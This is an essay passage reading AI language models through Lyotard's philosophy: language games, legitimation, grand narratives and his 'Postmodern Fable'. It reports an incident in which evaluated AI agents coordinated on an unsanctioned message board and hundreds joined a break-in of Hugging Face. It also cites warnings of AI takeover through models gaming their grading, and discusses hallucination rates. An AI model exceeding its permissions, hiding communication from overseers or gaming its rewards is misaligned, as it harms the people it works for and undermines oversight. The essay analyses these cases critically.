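The theory around 3SUM changed more deeply. Researchers had proved many "reductions", which convert a fast method for one problem into a fast method for another. They mostly read these as evidence that the problems were hard, since nobody could find the fast methods. After Claude's discovery, the same reductions gave them faster methods for a family of problems. Researchers had to reinterpret a large body of proofs, although their standard for what counts as a proof had not changed.

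People are making the more radical change, in what they accept as knowledge. If mathematicians accept a theorem because Lean has verified its proof, before anyone can explain it, they have changed the conditions for accepting a statement, which is what Lyotard meant by legitimation. This looks like paralogy, his term for a move that changes the rules. Yet the new rule also speeds up the production of theorems, and companies with a great deal of computing power have the most to gain from it. Lyotard set paralogy against efficiency and left no place for a rule change that increases efficiency.

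### A system without alternatives

Paralogy mattered to Lyotard partly because he saw no way to replace the system as a whole. According to *System Failure*, he thought the end of metanarratives had left no alternative to liberal democratic capitalism. The article argues against him using one of his own later ideas, the "sign of history", which he took from Kant. A sign of history is an event that indicates where history may be going. Kant's example was the enthusiasm that the French Revolution aroused in people who only watched it. *System Failure* reads several historical events as signs that the system is failing, and concludes that nobody can hold Lyotard's pessimistic view any longer.

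That may be right about liberal democracy, but performativity could outlast it. A government can abolish free elections and still demand more results from its scientists for less money. If Simons is right that capitalism is only one form of performativity, performativity could also outlast capitalism. In 1918, for example, Lenin recommended that Soviet industry try the American engineer Frederick Taylor's methods for getting more work out of each hour.

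## Do language models play language games, and has AI revived the grand narrative?

Lyotard opposed efficiency as a universal standard partly because he thought that language games have no common measure. Wittgenstein had used language games to show that words get their meaning from what people do together, as when a builder calls "slab" and an assistant brings one, whereas Lyotard treated them as contests. "To speak is to fight", he wrote, in the sense of playing, and every utterance is a move in a game. Speakers need not be trying to win, since people also invent phrases for pleasure. But he suspected that this pleasure also comes from beating an opponent, even if the only opponent is the accepted language.

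Sonderling notes in *To speak is to fight* that Lyotard faulted communication theorists for treating consensus as the natural state of society. Mota stresses in *A pragmática agonística de Lyotard* that contests between speakers also create relations of power. In Lyotard's own examples, someone who says "The university is sick" claims to know its condition, and the listener can accept or reject the claim. Someone who says "Give money to the university" claims a right to ask, in the broad sense that even a sinner praying for mercy does. The two statements belong to different language games, and no higher rule converts one claim into the other.

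### Who makes the move?

Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that when a language model writes "The university is sick", the sentence becomes a move in a language game only when a person takes it up. The argument starts from Wittgenstein's remarks on rules. A machine can print the right sums without following the rule of addition, because following a rule means belonging to a practice in which other people can correct you and ask you to justify yourself. Fenoglio adds the philosopher Robert Brandom's idea that speakers keep score of one another's commitments, and that anyone who asserts something has to defend it or take it back.

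On this view, people and language models communicate, but only people decide whether an output is correct and answer for its consequences, and an output that nobody takes up has no standing. A 2024 case fits this account well. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

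Fenoglio says that this holds however capable the models become. The test is whether a speaker occupies a position in a practice of mutual assessment, so nothing a model does could refute the thesis. But the thesis therefore depends on human institutions, which can change. Legislators have already allowed companies to make contracts and be sued, though a company has no mind. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems a comparable position.

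*Jean-François Lyotard's Anti-Humanist Agonistics* (Lovasz, 2025) reads Lyotard in nearly the opposite way. It relies mainly on *The Differend* (1983), where Lyotard wrote less about games and more about "phrases" and the genres that link them. A phrase always calls for another, and a genre such as law or economics favours some continuations over others. In this account, what people call their intentions are pressures that the genres exert on them. Lovasz writes that people are "played instead of players" and that discourse organises itself.

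Lovasz does not discuss language models, but the argument implies that machine-written text is no special case, because discourse never needed a human speaker at its centre. Lyotard gave a cat's expressive tail as an example of something non-human that can take part in a phrase. But Lovasz's reading leaves little room for anyone to object. Lovasz quotes the philosopher Jeff Noonan, who asks how people who are only nodes in a network could notice that language has put them in a bad position. In *The Postmodern Condition*, Lyotard also placed each person at a node in the circuits of communication, but he added that even the least privileged have some power over the messages that pass through them.

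An incident in July 2026 tests both accounts. During a security evaluation, OpenAI agents, programs in which a model acts by itself over many steps, broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Discussing the break-in, Fenoglio argues that people set the objective and the permissions and remain accountable. California sued OpenAI over the attack, which suggests that it agrees.

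But Fenoglio also holds that an exchange between machines does not count as communication until a human takes it up. On this view, the agents' messages became communication only when an investigator read them, which is odd because they had already spread among hundreds of attackers. Lovasz's picture of discourse that runs by itself describes the message board better, but it is much less useful for deciding whom to hold legally responsible.

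### One model in every register

The same model can write a sermon, a lab report and a marriage proposal. Lyotard thought that even a tiny change to a rule produces a different game, so his language games have sharp borders. *Language as Mathematical Structure* (Vartziotis, 2026) treats language as one continuous space, in which each word has a position and a "field". The field's strength at any point is the word's own strength multiplied by a factor that shrinks with distance from the word. A phrase's field is the sum of its words' fields, plus terms for interactions between pairs and triples of words. In "the judge left the court", for example, "judge" pulls the meaning of "court" towards the law, whereas "racket" would pull it towards tennis.

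Language models do something similar when they calculate how much each word in a passage should affect the representation of another. In such a space, a small change of wording usually moves a text a small distance, and there is no clear point where advice becomes an order. But Vartziotis's fields are still mostly an analogy with physics, and Vartziotis admits having no principled way to choose the number of dimensions or the functions. Vartziotis is also undecided about language games, listing them at one point as a by-product of the mathematics but concluding that they set the boundary conditions within which the fields operate.

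Models keep the wording of different language games separate fairly well. A model asked to decide a dispute over a tenant's deposit can write a judgment in correct legal language, with findings and an order to pay, but the landlord can ignore it because no court issued it. Models mix games more easily within a single answer. A reply to a frightened patient may state a finding, recommend a treatment and offer comfort, all in the same assured tone. Doctors do this too, but the patient can usually tell when a doctor has moved from reporting to consoling.

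Training also brings in something close to the common measure that Lyotard said did not exist. Raters might choose the better of two condolence letters, while a program checks which of two tax calculations is right. Developers can turn both verdicts into scores and use them to adjust the same parameters. Lovasz cites a passage in which Lyotard accuses capitalism of treating the differences between genres as negligible, and one could make the same complaint about a single scale of reward. The complaint is only partly fair, because the raters may have judged tact while the program checked the sum, so the two games can share a unit of reward and still have different rules.

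### A "perfect postmodern machine"?

The best-known postmodern claim about language is that texts refer only to other texts. Mishra (2025), in *Large Language Models*, calls language models "perfect postmodern machines" because they fit this claim. Mishra argues that they recombine patterns from millions of texts, describe events they never witnessed whether or not the descriptions are true, and cannot follow Wittgenstein's advice to keep silent about what cannot be put into words. Mishra concludes that these systems fulfil Lyotard's prediction that grand narratives and unified theories of truth would break down.

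Mishra's argument gives Lyotard one sentence, and it is the weakest. Lyotard presented the loss of belief in grand narratives as something that had already happened, and it concerned how knowledge is justified, not whether words can refer to things. In the 1979 book, he says that a statement of fact treats its object as something that "demands to be correctly identified". Mishra relies much more on Jacques Derrida, on Jean Baudrillard's copies without originals, and on Julia Kristeva, who described every text as a mosaic of others. Kristeva's mosaic is a reasonable account of how models learn from text, but most people also know the boiling point of nitrogen only from reading, and their belief is still about nitrogen.

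Models also differ in how indifferent they are to truth. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) puts this rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

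A model that knows more facts can still have a higher rate, because the rate is not the share of all answers that are wrong. And a model that declines to answer may only have learned that declining earns a better score. Even so, Argon declined to answer 96 of those 100 questions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the machine cannot be silent.

The figures also pose a problem for Fenoglio, who argues that "hallucination", the usual word for such invented answers, arises when people expect truth from a system that never committed itself to it, and not from a failure inside the machine. That expectation may explain why people count a false sentence as an error, but it can't explain why one model produces so many more false sentences than another when people expect the same of both.

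### A new story of emancipation

The companies that build these models show less incredulity towards grand narratives. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a statement on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company describes as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. He wanted AGI to "empower humanity to maximally flourish in the universe". He expected it to speed up the economy and science, acknowledged risks of misuse and accidents, and asked for the benefits to be widely and fairly shared.

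This closely resembles the French story of emancipation, except that the French republicans wanted the people to learn the science themselves. In Altman's version, a company builds the system and people can enjoy its benefits without learning anything. Altman does say that humanity should determine its own future and calls for a global conversation about who governs AGI.

*AI and the future of humanity* (Peters, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) discusses the statement at length. In the opening essay, Michael Peters borrows Lyotard's vocabulary but not his argument. He says that the old Enlightenment "metanarratives" of a disinterested search for truth now seem quaint, and that a postmodern idea of science fits no better, because ChatGPT gives the answer first and leaves people to verify it afterwards. The essay neither mentions Lyotard nor calls the promise of AGI a grand narrative.

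Marianna Papastephanou, one of the scholars who replied to Peters, comes much closer to making that charge. She argues that Altman's statement radicalises one part of the Enlightenment, the wish to amplify humanity by technical means. She also counts four uses of "we want" in its three principles and asks who "we" are. An ordinary citizen's wants have no comparable influence on the global conversation. Her question is close to Lyotard's about the legislator, since a story about humanity does not by itself authorise anyone to act on humanity's behalf.

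Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, tells a rival story in which humanity may lose control of its own history instead of completing it. *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, November 2026) reports that he told an audience in Toronto there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

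The warning can justify institutions, such as laboratories that test models or governments that restrict them, as effectively as the promise can. That doesn't make it a myth, and Christiano's account includes a mechanism that researchers can look for in actual models, which nobody could do with Hegel's spirit. The mechanism also resembles the performativity Lyotard complained about, because in both a measure of success displaces the purpose it was supposed to serve.

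Fenoglio thinks models have no goals that could oppose ours, and so would reject the word "takeover". But Fenoglio accepts that systems exploit flaws in their rewards, and compares this to metal fatigue in an aircraft, which has no goals either. Metal fatigue can still cause a crash, so the comparison gives no reason to think the danger is small.

### Belief or decoration

People may still believe these stories, which would mean that Lyotard announced the end of belief too early. Or they may now tell them to win support for decisions they make on other grounds. The second idea is already in the 1979 book, where Lyotard remarked that scientists who appear on television after a discovery recount an epic of knowledge, and that states pay for such epics because they need the public's consent. Liz Jackson, another of Peters's co-authors, is similarly suspicious of technologists who offer the world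 the greatest new thing and will, "coincidentally", make a lot of money from it.

The two explanations can be told apart when the story conflicts with financial interests. OpenAI's history offers evidence for both. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a non-profit to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, years before it had a product to sell, so the story was more than an advertisement. In November 2023, the non-profit's board, which owed its duty to that mission and not to investors, dismissed Altman for a lack of candour. He returned within five days, after almost all the staff threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return. This looks like a victory for performance, but it is not conclusive, because many of those employees may have believed that Altman served the mission better than the board did.

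Peter Caws raises an older objection to the idea that such stories support research. In *The Fading of the Postmodern*, a review of one of Lyotard's later books, he argues that most scientists would have been astonished to learn that a grand narrative legitimated their work. In his view, scientific discoveries raised questions, and the grand narratives came afterwards as answers. OpenAI is a partial exception, since its story helped to get the research started. But Caws is right about the results, since people don't rely on the promise that AGI will set humanity free when they decide whether to accept a measurement of a model's accuracy.

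### The fable of the dying sun

Lyotard later wrote his own story about the far future, "A Postmodern Fable", which came out in German in 1992 and in French a year later. In it, the sun will explode in four and a half billion years (astronomers expect it to swell and then shrink). Until then, energy on Earth forms ever more complex systems despite the general drift towards disorder. Cells appear, then sexual reproduction, human societies and a language that can refer to itself. In the end, all research, from monetary theory to sports technology, turns out to have been preparation for remodelling or replacing the human body so that the brain can run on energy from elsewhere in the cosmos. Something leaves the planet before the explosion, and Lyotard calls it the Human and its Brain, "or rather the Brain and its Human".

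Lyotard denied that his fable was a modern grand narrative. In a modern grand narrative, he argued, the hero hopes and expects to reach perfection, as the people do in the story of emancipation. The hero of the fable is energy, which expects nothing, and human beings are one of its temporary forms. He asked readers to reflect on the fable rather than believe it.

Yet in a passage that Caws quotes, Lyotard also describes the fable as the grand narrative that the postmodern world insists on telling about itself after the others have failed. His denial therefore applies only to the hope that a grand narrative offers. The fable still functions as one, because it gives every science a place in one long development, as German philosophers once wanted the story of spirit to do. Caws finds little in the fable beyond ordinary modern science and some science fiction, and notes that Lyotard defends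 it by saying that physicists, biologists and economists take it seriously.

The story may still be too anthropomorphic even without a human hero. Woodward (2025) discusses the philosopher Keith Ansell Pearson, who makes this objection to the version told by transhumanists, people who hope to surpass the human condition through technology. In their version, growing complexity replaces humanity as the hero.

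*Lyotard's Brain and/or the Mathematical Universe* takes the fable literally, which it says is partly deliberate, and asks whether AI has brought the ending closer. It first discusses the engineer James Lovelock, who predicted that "cyborgs" descended from today's AI would replace humans as the beings who understand the cosmos. Electronic signals can in theory travel about a million times faster than signals in nerves, so a day's flight to Australia would feel to such a being like nearly 3,000 years. Lovelock's version restores much of what Lyotard had removed, including a hero whose task is to understand the universe, much as Hegel's spirit was supposed to do.

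The article then goes further and brings in the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that reality is a mathematical structure. Under this hypothesis, a person is an elaborate braid in spacetime, and thinking is a pattern that already exists there rather than something that happens. The article suggests that language models make this less strange because they handle words as positions in a space with many dimensions. That is a weak reason to accept the hypothesis, since describing something mathematically, as engineers do with traffic, doesn't show that it is a mathematical structure.

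The article's case against Lyotard's older doubts about machines is better. In "Can Thought Go On Without a Body?", an essay from the 1980s, an engineer says that human thought works with vague, ambiguous data and by analogy, which computers of the time did badly. The article replies that this is now a fair description of machine learning. A philosopher in the same essay says that thinking hurts because it means giving up what is comfortable and already thought, so a thinking machine would have to suffer from the burden of its memory. The article answers that a mathematical structure could contain pain too, but this doesn't settle the question, since nobody knows which structures do.
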